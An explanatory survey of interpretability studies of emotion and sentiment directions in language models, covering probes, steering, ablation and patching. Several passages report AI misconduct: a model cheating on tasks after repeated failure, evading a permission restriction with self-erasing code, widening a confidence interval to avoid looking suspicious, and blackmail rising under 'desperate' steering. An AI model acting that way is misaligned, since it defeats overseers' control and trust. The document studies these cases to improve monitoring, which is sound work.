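A probe for fear can respond to a message with no fear words. The fear may belong to the user or to somebody the user describes, or it may suit the reply the model is about to write. Sometimes nobody is afraid, as when the vector for "terrified" responds to a message from a cheerful user who has taken an overdose. Anyone who monitors a deployed model needs to tell these cases apart, because a frightened user and an AI agent about to do something desperate require different responses.

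### The user's message and the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a good reply. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they're nothing. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The researchers read the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

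Readings from the user's message and from the colon just before the reply correlated at only r = 0.11. At the colon, the reading for the "loving" vector rose for all eight prompts, whatever mood the user was in. The researchers also had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with those from the user's message. The same vector therefore mostly reflects the user's emotion in the user's message and the tone of the coming reply at the colon a few tokens later.

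The 0.87 correlation comes from only eight prompts, and part of it may not depend on what the prompts say. If "loving" scores high on everything the assistant writes, it will score high both at the colon and in the reply, whatever the prompt. Subtracting each vector's average over the prompts before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

The three correlations also barely fit together. If they all came from the same readings, the correlation between the user's message and the reply could be at most

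> 0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²) × (1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59

The reported value is at this limit, which would mean the two earlier readings together predict the reply's scores almost perfectly. That is implausible, so the researchers probably used somewhat different vectors or tokens for the two analyses.

Emotion vectors also respond to the emotions of people who aren't taking part in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again in another sentence. When a word such as "her" in that sentence refers to a calm friend, the "calm" vector responds weakly in the early layers and more strongly in the later ones. The vector for the other person's emotion stays weak throughout. The model may be copying the word "calm" from the first sentence, but even then it has to pick the word that describes the right person.

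Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the operative emotion, meaning the emotion concept most relevant to the current passage and to predicting what comes next. A high fear score then indicates that fear is relevant at this point in the text, but not who is afraid.

### Present speaker and other speaker

To separate the speakers more systematically, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. From these dialogues they computed four sets of emotion vectors, depending on whose turns they read and whose emotion they used as the label:

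| | Human's turns | Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Label is the human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Label is the assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

To get the vector for an angry human on the assistant's turns, for example, the researchers average the assistant's turns over all dialogues with an angry human. Because emotions are paired at random, the assistant has every emotion about equally often in those dialogues. Its emotions should therefore cancel, as the shared topics do in the stories, so what remains comes from the human's anger.

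For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The model seems to use different directions for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger. The original story vectors are closer to the present-speaker set. A story-based anger probe applied to the assistant's turns should therefore respond only weakly to the user's anger, unless the assistant becomes angry too.

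Neither set is specific to the assistant. The researchers found no significant difference between, for example, the vector for an angry assistant on its own turns and the vector for an angry human on theirs. The two would differ if the model had a special direction for the assistant's anger. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave nearly the same vectors, and so did presenting the dialogues as stories told by the assistant. The researchers infer that the model learned these directions mainly from human-written text, before it was trained to play an assistant.

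This doesn't rule out an assistant-specific state. Two vectors can be highly similar and still differ in a small but important way, and averaging over all of a speaker's tokens can hide a signal that appears at only a few of them. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such representations.

The other-speaker vectors don't isolate the partner's emotion either. The vector for an angry partner is closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For a frightened partner, the closest is "valiant" (0.27), followed by "paranoid" (0.25). A probe labelled "user is angry" may therefore partly detect an apology. This overlap could be a real feature of the model, but it could also come from the dialogues. If Claude wrote an apologetic assistant opposite an angry human when it was supposed to write a cheerful one,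 the assistant's emotions wouldn't cancel properly.

### The search for a lasting state

The emotion vectors track the emotion in the current passage, whereas a person who has just had bad news usually stays sad while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant there.

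The dialogues cover 15 emotions and come in five types. Each dialogue opens with a short scenario that states how a character feels, and the types differ in how that feeling relates to what the character then says. The researchers trained a single logistic regression on the character's turns from all five types and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data. Chance accuracy is 1 in 15, or 6.7%.

| Type of dialogue | What the character says | Accuracy |
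|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Words that fit the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hidden | Words that show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | A neutral conversation about something else | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, story writing | A story whose characters feel a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | Remarks about someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The probe identified the hidden emotion in three out of four cases, although the character's words showed a different one. But its scores on natural documents were very low, and the highest-scoring passages showed little emotion, so the researchers suspected that it had fitted peculiarities of the generated dialogues rather than hidden emotion.

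In their view, if the model tracks a character's lasting emotion, it may do so in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or the information may not be present at every token. Attention computes "key" and "value" vectors for each token, which later tokens can use to find and copy information. The model could store the fact that a character is sad in the keys and values of the sentence that mentioned it, and retrieve it only when it becomes relevant.

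*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for texts about objects in boxes. The models didn't consistently keep the contents of all the boxes in their hidden states, and seem to have gathered a box's contents only once a question about that box appeared in the text. The paper also warns that high accuracy can be misleading. One probe was right 88% of the time about whether an object was in a box, but it found only 29% of the objects that were there, and only 13% of its positive answers were correct.

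### Why the held-out scores were misleading

In the dialogues Sofroniew and colleagues built, the opening scenario names the character's emotion. Attention could copy information about that word into the character's turns, as it can with a role-play instruction. The lasting-state probe may therefore have learned to recover the label from this information, without detecting any state of the character.

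The neutral-topic dialogues are especially informative because the researchers took existing neutral conversations and had a model add a scenario to each. For the other four types, a model wrote the scenario and the character's words together, so the emotion could influence the dialogue. Even when prompted to hide the emotion, the model may have left hints in the choice of subject or the length of the turns. Such hints could explain why accuracy is much higher for these types than for the existing conversations. But a genuine lasting state might also be weaker when the topic is unrelated, so the gap alone doesn't show that hints are responsible.

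The probe also did worse when characters expressed their emotion openly (71.3%) than when they talked about someone else's (82.6%), which is odd because open expression should make a speaker's emotion easier to detect.

The held-out tenth couldn't reveal any of these problems because it came from the same prompts as the training data. If the probe relied on the emotion named in the scenario, it could do the same on the test dialogues. The researchers could have trained on four types of dialogue and tested on the fifth, or used dialogues by a different author. They could also have deleted the scenario and run the probe again. Without the scenario, accuracy on the ready-made conversations would have to fall to about chance, since nothing else in the text is connected with the label.

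In the test on natural documents, a messy list of top-scoring passages doesn't prove that a probe is useless, because Hollowell found that ordinary emotion vectors often peak on punctuation and function words. The very low scores overall are stronger evidence against the probe, though this could also be because ordinary documents contain few clear cases of a speaker with a lasting, unexpressed emotion.

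### Hidden emotion or denial?

Sofroniew and colleagues also computed separate vectors from dialogues in which a character hides one emotion and displays another. They paired each of the 15 emotions, as the hidden one, with each of the other 14, and used 100 dialogues per pair. In one example, Cameron has missed a promotion and is desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the person who was promoted will do well in the job.

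The natural passages that scored highest on such a vector were mostly about people denying or evading an emotion, with phrases such as "I am not angry". When the researchers used the sadness version to steer a text about a grieving man, he answered "I'm fine." They therefore call these directions emotion deflection vectors, rather than vectors for a hidden emotion such as desperation beneath a calm surface.

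The dialogues were labelled with Cameron's desperation, but unlike in ordinary dialogues, Cameron concealed it, and the vector picked up the concealment. This matters for interpreting the assistant's own replies. When users insult the assistant, the anger deflection vector becomes active during its reply, but the ordinary anger vector does not. This pattern could reflect suppressed anger, or it could arise because the model recognises that most people would be angry at this point and that the reply is polite.

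### Emotions or situations?

Even if a probe separates the speakers correctly, it may respond to the situation they are in instead of their emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, compares two explanations of Anthropic's results:

- The model has representations that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. Desperation, for example, makes extreme measures more likely.
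- The model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors detect part of this because people describe such situations in emotional language.

The stories used to derive the vectors don't separate a character's desperation from the desperate situation, because desperate characters are usually in desperate situations. A direction for "no options left" would score high on the same stories as a direction for desperation.

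Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When that model repeatedly failed at a task, its "desperate" vector rose, then fell when the model found a way to cheat. Peiris interprets this as a change in the situation, from having no way forward to having one. In another case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs, because emotions depend on what someone believes.

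Peiris also sees a tension between two of the system card's results. Positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely, yet desperation, which is negative, preceded cheating. These results conflict only if all negative emotions have the same effect. Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while steering towards "desperate" increased it.

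### The proposed test

The system card also describes two episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. In one, it got around a permission restriction with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed both with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state into a small number of active features. These included features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but the system card gives no emotion readings for these episodes.

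Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on these episodes. If the probe readings don't change while the concealment features are active, the probes miss something important about the model's behaviour. If they show a recognisable pattern that rises and falls with the features, the emotional explanation remains possible. Anthropic could also compute the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which requires no new episodes. For a feature that detects unsafe code, the ten nearest emotion vectors had similarities of about 0.13. Each of them therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, although all 171 vectors together may account for more.

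Peiris also suggests the reverse test of applying the sparse autoencoder to the episodes of failure and cheating. If features for cheating appear before or as desperation rises, Peiris would conclude that desperation is a by-product of the situation and not the cause of the cheating.

A flat emotion reading during concealment would be a problem for emotion-based monitoring, but it would not show that the vectors represent situations, because an agent can conceal something calmly. The timing test is also inconclusive, because a person usually recognises a threat before becoming afraid, so an emotional explanation also predicts that features of the situation come first. A more useful test would compare two situations with equally few options but different emotions, and check whether the vector's reading differs between them.

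The dialogues with randomly assigned emotions come close to this, and they are probably Anthropic's best reply to Peiris. Both speakers discuss the same topic in the same conversation, yet the vectors distinguish them by emotion, which a representation of only the shared situation couldn't do. Peiris could answer that each speaker has their own situation, and the writer may well have invented different circumstances for a desperate speaker and a calm one.

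Some of Anthropic's steering results also help answer this question. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector and asked "What just happened?", the model answered that it had no information, rather than inventing a crisis. But when they steered with the present-speaker vector for desperation after a simple greeting, it begged to be allowed to go to a sick son's school. The finding that steering towards desperation increases blackmail doesn't settle the question, because both explanations predict it if the vector overlaps with the model's representation of having no options. Peiris misdescribes one of the steering results, saying that steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. In fact, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model cheated more often without sounding desperate.

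Anthropic should run both the 171 story vectors and the deflection vectors on the concealment episodes, because the deflection vectors could detect emotional content even when readings on the story vectors are flat. In a blackmail transcript, the anger deflection vector was active while the assistant wrote a polite threat, and the ordinary anger vector was less active. The deflection vectors also kept about 80% of their length after the researchers removed the part that lay in the space of the story vectors.

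### The same event in different tones

A speaker can also report the same good or bad news formally, casually or enthusiastically. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes how a model represents sentiment. They took 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, and had GPT-4o write a positive and a negative version in each of four tones and for each of four audiences. That gave 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. For each event and style, they computed the difference

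> d = h(positive version) − h(negative version)

and averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared sentiment direction.

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for new events had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with this shared direction. But removing it from the differences for individual events left 83% to 91% of their length. Du and colleagues conclude that a single sentiment direction doesn't fully describe how the models represent sentiment.

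The two results are compatible. Suppose every difference consists of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2 in a random direction. Removing the shared part leaves 2/√5, or 89%, of each difference's length. Averaging the differences over the 33 test events shrinks the individual part to 2/√33, or about 0.35, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the shared direction. The remainder could be just as large if tone and audience made no difference, because it also contains everything specific to the event and its wording.

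The evidence that style matters comes from a further test by Du and colleagues, who removed the shared direction and tried to identify the tone or audience from what remained. Their accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict shuffled baseline for tone, and 5 to 33 points above it for audience. Erasing three directions associated with tone, or three associated with audience, then reduced their measures of that style to between 46% and 64% of the original values. Erasing three random directions had almost no effect.

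A probe trained only on enthusiastic texts could therefore learn part of the difference between enthusiastic praise and enthusiastic complaint, and give misleading scores on formal messages. The study doesn't show whether the model represents tone separately from the wording, because changing the tone means changing the wording. It also doesn't vary who has the feeling. Its events are synthetic, and the models it tests have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

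### The same words with different targets

Du and colleagues describe the same event in different words. A test for the model's own state has to change what happens to the model without changing the wording. Two studies of pain come close to this.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a pain direction for each of 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, other unpleasant things and neutral subjects. They then ran the models on 420 short conversations in which the user mistreated the assistant, the user was suffering, or the content was neutral. They measured each model's score along its pain direction just before the assistant's reply. The table gives average scores in standard deviations from each model's overall mean.

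| Direction | Mistreatment of the assistant | Suffering of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The pain direction responds to harm aimed at the assistant, while the other two respond more to the user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Static word vectors did not reproduce the gap of 1.03 between the two kinds of conversation; their gaps ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Praise addressed to the assistant scored about zero, so the word "you" isn't enough to raise the pain score. When the user directed the same insults at themselves ("I'm an idiot"), the pain score's rise above the neutral conversations was about half as large.

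Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same distinction, and it could explain why users with a migraine or a broken arm produced the lowest pain scores, well below casual chat. The researchers read the direction at a token where the next speaker is an assistant about to give calm medical advice.

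*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) controlled the wording more tightly by quoting the same 20 insults and threats in three settings. The target was the assistant, a coworker who was about to hear them, or the user, whose partner had said them. To remove the effect of the setting, Ferrara compared the insults and threats in each setting with 20 neutral requests in the same setting.

Insults to the assistant raise the pain score most at some layers, while insults to other people raise it most at others, so a study of only one layer could support either conclusion. At the late layers Ferrara first examined, insults to the assistant raised the score in all three models, but the same insults to a coworker or the user raised it more. Ferrara then recomputed the direction at every layer. Insults to the assistant clearly produced the highest score in 15 of 64 layers in a Qwen model with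 32 billion parameters, 6 of 28 in a smaller Qwen model and 3 of 32 in a Llama model. Most of these were early or middle layers.

### Varying only the model's circumstances

A stricter design would avoid insults, which have negative sentiment whoever receives them. It could start with a status line in which only one number differs, such as "90,000 of 500,000 tokens used" or "490,000 of 500,000 tokens used". The same dull passage, such as the documentation of a file format, would follow in every version. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" vector rise when Claude noticed during a coding task that it had used 501,000 tokens, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

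The researcher would also vary whose limit it is. The status line could describe the assistant's own task, a job that the user is running, or the log of another AI system that the assistant is reading. For each owner, the quantity of interest is

> D = score with little budget left − score with plenty left

The researcher would measure D on the identical passage and again just before the reply. The question should have a short factual answer, such as a number from the passage, so that the model is unlikely to plan a worried or soothing tone. Some versions should put the passage in the user's turn and others in the assistant's, to separate the assistant from whoever is speaking.

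| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| D is about zero everywhere | The probe detects no lasting state, though the model may recall its circumstances when they become relevant |
| D is similar for all owners | The probe tracks pressure or danger in the text, whoever faces it |
| D is largest when the limit belongs to the current speaker | The probe tracks the present speaker's emotion |
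| D is largest for the assistant's own limit, on both speakers' turns | The model represents the assistant's circumstances separately |
| D appears only before replies that allow an emotional tone | The probe tracks the tone of the planned reply |

The researcher should repeat this with other resources, such as time or remaining attempts, because a probe might respond to the digits themselves. Including cases where a high number is good news, such as the share of tests passed, would also help.

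The fourth result would be the strongest evidence for a state specific to the assistant. The status line is still part of the text, though, so a good text classifier could also detect that the assistant is short of tokens. The result would show that the model represents this shortage in a distinctive way, but not that the shortage affects the model's behaviour the way desperation affects a person's.

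## Do interventions show what a probe measures?

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. The hidden states for a film review may contain its sentiment, its language and its length, and the model may use only one of these to choose the next word. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses, because accuracy depends only on the hidden states and the labels. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden states along it while the model runs and see how the output changes.

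### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state h, and ablation removes whatever part of h lies along it. Activation patching copies a hidden state from the model's run on one text into its run on another, and it can be limited to the part along one direction. For a direction v of length 1:

> steering: new h = h + s v
>
> ablation: new h = h − (v · h) v
>
> patching along v: new h = h − (v · h) v + (v · h′) v

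Here s is the strength of the push and h′ is the hidden state from the other text. If v = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and h′ = (−2, 1), then steering with s = 2 gives (5, 4), ablation gives (0, 4) and patching gives (−2, 4).

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes association, which a probe can establish, from necessity and sufficiency. Ablation tests whether the probe's direction is necessary for a task. Steering tests whether adding more of it is sufficient to change the output. Patching tests whether the difference between two texts' activations at one point in the model explains why their outputs differ.

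Removing a direction from a model and adding it can give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses it. Radwan removed a valence axis from every token at every layer of Qwen3-8B, and the model's accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is about chance. Yet adding the axis during generation did not steer models in the Qwen or Gemma families. It did steer Llama models, although removing it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. So a model can depend on a direction that doesn't steer it, and removing a direction that does steer it can have little effect if the model has the same information elsewhere.

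### The sentiment direction

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) applied all three methods to positive and negative tone. The ablation used film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing one direction from every token at every layer reduced it to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

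Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, almost half of the full loss, so the model seems to gather the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it. This may partly explain why Hollowell's emotion vectors so often peak on punctuation.

Tigges and colleagues removed a direction that, unlike an ordinary probe, they had trained to change the model's output as much as possible when patched. In a test on Pythia-1.4b, patching along such a direction reversed the model's classification in 53.5% of pairs of reviews, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means, 16.8% for logistic regression and 0.6% for a random direction. Most emotion vectors are differences of means, so removing one would probably have a smaller effect than the 76%.

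### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in every possible pair, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

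They then asked the model how it would feel about each of the 64 activities and measured the activation of the emotion vectors on the words naming the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at r = 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at r = −0.74.

For the steering test, they added an emotion vector at the words for half of the activities and repeated all the choices. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated d points above its rival wins with probability

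> 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An activity that used to win half the time would therefore win about 77% of the time after the "blissful" steering and 15% after the "hostile" steering. The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors and found that the more strongly a vector's readings had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85). They also found that emotion vectors influence misconduct such as cheating on tasks, blackmail and flattery.

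The preference results are good evidence that the model uses these directions, but they don't require 35 separate emotions. Suppose each vector consists of some amount of valence and a remainder that has no effect on preference:

> v(e) = a(e) × valence + remainder(e)

If the model prefers activities with a positive reading on the valence direction, and adding valence makes an activity more attractive, then both the correlation and the steering effect will grow with a(e), which is large and positive for "blissful" and large and negative for "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the correlation and the steering effect would then be closely related even if only the valence direction had any effect. Valence is the main axis along which the emotion vectors differ, and accounts for 26% of their variance. Evidence of specific emotions would have to come from vectors that change preference more or less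 than their valence predicts.

### Removing emotion from a sentiment classifier

Khan and colleagues compare emotion directions with a sentiment direction in two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their sentiment probe for tweets reads only the scores on eight GoEmotions directions, and it is 88.66% accurate in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Probes that use random directions are 53% and 54% accurate, and probes that use the full hidden state are 91.70% and 93.46% accurate. The eight directions therefore contain most of the sentiment information that a linear probe can find.

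To test whether the models use the space spanned by the eight directions, the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that lies in it. The models' own accuracy on 600 tweets fell by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because more of a hidden state lies in the emotion space than in a random one. Removing the emotion space changed the hidden states by 4.66% and 8.10% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for random subspaces. Radwan's ablation has the same problem. Its three random directions had the same length as the valence axis, but ablating a direction v removes (v · h) v from a hidden state h, and the size of that change can differ greatly between directions of equal length.

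Khan and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they removed only a fraction β of the emotion component:

> new h = h − β × (part of h in the emotion space)

They chose β separately for each tweet so that the hidden states changed as much as under random removal. The change in squared length grows with β², so the averages above imply a β of roughly √(0.77 / 4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35 / 8.10) = 0.21 in the larger one.

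| | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing removed | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Accuracy, random subspace removed | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Accuracy, matched emotion removal | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| Extra loss from emotion removal, in points | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| 95% interval for the extra loss | 1.21 to 3.67 | 0.22 to 2.05 |

The extra losses amounted to about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. Both were statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, although a stricter set of intervals excluded zero only for the smaller model. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

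Even the clearer result, for tweets, isn't specific to emotion. About 59% and 57% of the squared length of the models' sentiment direction lies inside the emotion space, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces, so removing the emotion space also removes a lot of sentiment. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. A useful next step would be to take the sentiment direction out of the emotion space, then check whether removing the rest still does more damage than removing a random subspace.

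They also steered the models by pushing the hidden state by up to 5% of its length, a tenth of the strength used in Anthropic's preference experiment. The table shows how much the largest push changed the log-probability of answering "positive" relative to "negative".

| Direction added | Tweets, 0.5 billion | Tweets, 3 billion | Film reviews, 0.5 billion | Film reviews, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
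| Valence from emotion vectors | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| The same, after removing neutral variation | 0.393 | 1.214 | 0.799 | 1.208 |
| Sentiment, from positive and negative texts | 0.398 | 1.305 | 1.185 | 2.326 |
| Strongest of 50 random directions | 0.187 | 0.590 | 0.219 | 0.473 |

The plain sentiment direction has the largest effect in every column. Unless neutral variation is removed, the emotion-based direction does worse than the strongest random one. Yet removing that variation hardly changes the probes' accuracy, which falls from 88.66% to 87.99% in the smaller model. A logistic regression can combine the eight scores so that irrelevant components cancel, but steering also pushes the model along those components.

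Each of the eight emotion directions changed the answer as expected. For instance, joy made "positive" more likely and sadness made it less likely. But with only two possible answers, this test can't show that the fear and anger directions have different effects.

The study also gives a direct example of information that a model doesn't fully use. The smaller model's own answers were right for 85.88% of the tweets, while a classifier that combined the model's output with the emotion scores was right for 92.14%. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, though, adding the emotion scores to a classifier that had only the model's output changed accuracy by between −0.30 and +1.58 points.

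### A patch from the wrong emotion

Patching could tell us more about individual emotions, because the researcher can choose a source text whose emotion differs from the target's. Keeman copied hidden states from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without those keywords. The copied states came from the colon just before the model names the emotion.

When both texts had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 6 or 7 of 8 pairs. When the emotions differed, it succeeded in all 17 pairs. Keeman infers that the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotionally significant, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the vignette.

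The samples are too small to show that mismatched patches work better. A success rate of 87.5% in the 8 same-emotion pairs means one failure. If that failure were equally likely to occur in any of the 25 pairs, it would occur in a same-emotion pair 32% of the time. Even at the lower rate of 75%, which means two failures, both would occur in same-emotion pairs by chance about 9% of the time.

The explanation also conflicts with the definition of success, which is a shift in the model's prediction towards the source emotion. If a patch from a rage text succeeds in a grief vignette, it has made "rage" more likely, so it must carry information about which emotion the source has. A general signal of significance should instead have made the model more confident of "grief". A simpler explanation for the gap is that the model is already inclined to answer "grief", so a grief patch can't shift its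 prediction much further.

The patch may transfer only the answer, not an emotion, because it copies the hidden state just before the model answers. One could check this by patching from a prompt in which the model is about to write "rage" for an unrelated reason, such as completing an alphabetical word list. If that patch works equally well, the original one isn't evidence about emotion.

Keeman also switched off whole layers. In the smallest assistant model, zeroing the output of one attention layer reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. But a layer contributes to many tasks, and without it the model may be unable to follow the text or the instructions. Switching off the same layer during a classification task with no emotional content would show how much of the loss is not specific to emotion.

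### Choices with the text held fixed

A steered model writes different words, and those words can influence what it does next. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment that rules out this influence. They built a valence vector from passages that depict four pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. In each session, a model described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", six times each without steering.

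The researchers then ran the finished transcript through the model again and added the vector only during the turns about one of the zones. They switched it off before asking in which zone the model would like to continue. The text was the same in every condition. Only the key and value vectors that attention had stored for it differed. The measure is

> effect = m(steered) − m(unsteered), where m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

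In one transcript, m rose from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by e^1.75, or about 5.8.

Positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so. The effect was robust in five of seven models. In the main model, 24 random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Controls like this are necessary because random directions sometimes change a model's output as much as a probe's direction does, as Martorell and Bianchi found with self-ratings.

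A random direction may not represent anything in a model, however, so Berg and Kaiser also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these directions changed the choice less than the valence vector did. The valence vector's effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so the vector can't just be making the name of the steered zone more likely.

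The vector seems to act as information about the place. In three models, the researchers rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during the passages about her visits. This moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. It also moved the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone.

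In another test, the model OLMo-2-32B could call a tool to remove the steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 7% under steering in random directions and 4–5% under positive steering. Berg and Kaiser point out that this test doesn't hold the text fixed, so the model may have reacted to the gloomy words it had written.

They treat valence as a single quantity and leave specific emotions to later work. Their results show that a broad distinction between good and bad states is enough to change a model's choices.

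### What plain sentiment can do

Plain sentiment directions also change tone. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue an enthusiastic film review, and the continuation became more negative as they subtracted more of their sentiment direction. Venkatesh took a direction from the difference between good and bad news and applied it to 50 neutral prompts. Adding it raised the valence of the likely next words in all three models, and subtracting it shifted them towards negative words for 70% to 84% of the prompts.

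So when steering with a "joy" vector makes a text more cheerful or an option more attractive, we can conclude that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents joy. If effects simply add up, which is roughly true for small pushes, the effect of an emotion vector has two parts:

> effect of v(e) = a(e) × effect of sentiment + effect of the remainder

Only the second part could be specific to the emotion, and comparisons with random directions don't isolate it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has almost no sentiment component, so a vector that worked purely through sentiment would easily outperform a random one.

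Removing several emotion vectors together doesn't isolate the second part either. Xing and colleagues removed the span of their six emotion vectors from the hidden states of images, and emotion recognition accuracy fell more than when they removed random directions. It fell less when they removed one emotion direction at a time. We would expect this if the vectors share information, some of which could be valence.

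### Comparing fear, anger and negative sentiment

A better test needs an outcome on which an emotion and plain sentiment predict different results. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but in human studies fear tends to make people choose safe options, while anger tends to make them take risks. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used this contrast to study the model Qwen3-4B. The model chose between a sure amount S and a gamble that pays G with probability p, and they fitted its choices with

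> p(gamble) = σ(τ × (pG − S) + b)

Here τ measures how strongly the choice depends on the expected gain, and b measures a general inclination to gamble.

When a prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled. When a prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Adding emotion directions to the hidden states produced milder shifts that also matched the human pattern, though less reliably. A single sentiment direction would not easily explain this, because fear and anger are both negative and should shift the model's gambling the same way. This result is better evidence for distinct emotions than a change in tone or general preference would be.

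Zhou reports a related effect in a model that assesses photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Without steering, the model identified only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings (10 of 37). Adding a fear direction, taken from emotional pictures that showed no structural damage, raised this to 75.7% (28 of 37). But false alarms also rose from none to about 10 of 28, as calculated from Zhou's published scores, so the model was classifying buildings as unsafe on less evidence, not detecting damage better.

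Neither random directions nor a happiness direction significantly affected the building assessments. If the fear direction worked only by making the model more negative, adding happiness should have reduced the number of warnings, as subtracting fear did. This is mild evidence that the effect of fear involves more than valence, but the happiness direction may just have been weak. A direction for another negative emotion, such as sadness, would be a more informative control.

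A researcher could combine these designs by running the same gambles with directions for fear, anger, and negative sentiment, and then with the fear and anger directions after removing their sentiment component. The sentiment direction should come from texts, such as product reviews, that are labeled only for tone.

| Direction added | Prediction if only sentiment matters | Prediction if specific emotions matter |
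|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | Some change in gambling, up or down | The same change |
| Fear | A change in the same direction, in proportion to its overlap with sentiment | Less gambling than the overlap predicts |
| Anger | A change in the same direction, in proportion to its overlap with sentiment | More gambling than the overlap predicts |
| Fear or anger without its sentiment component | No change | Less gambling with fear, more with anger |

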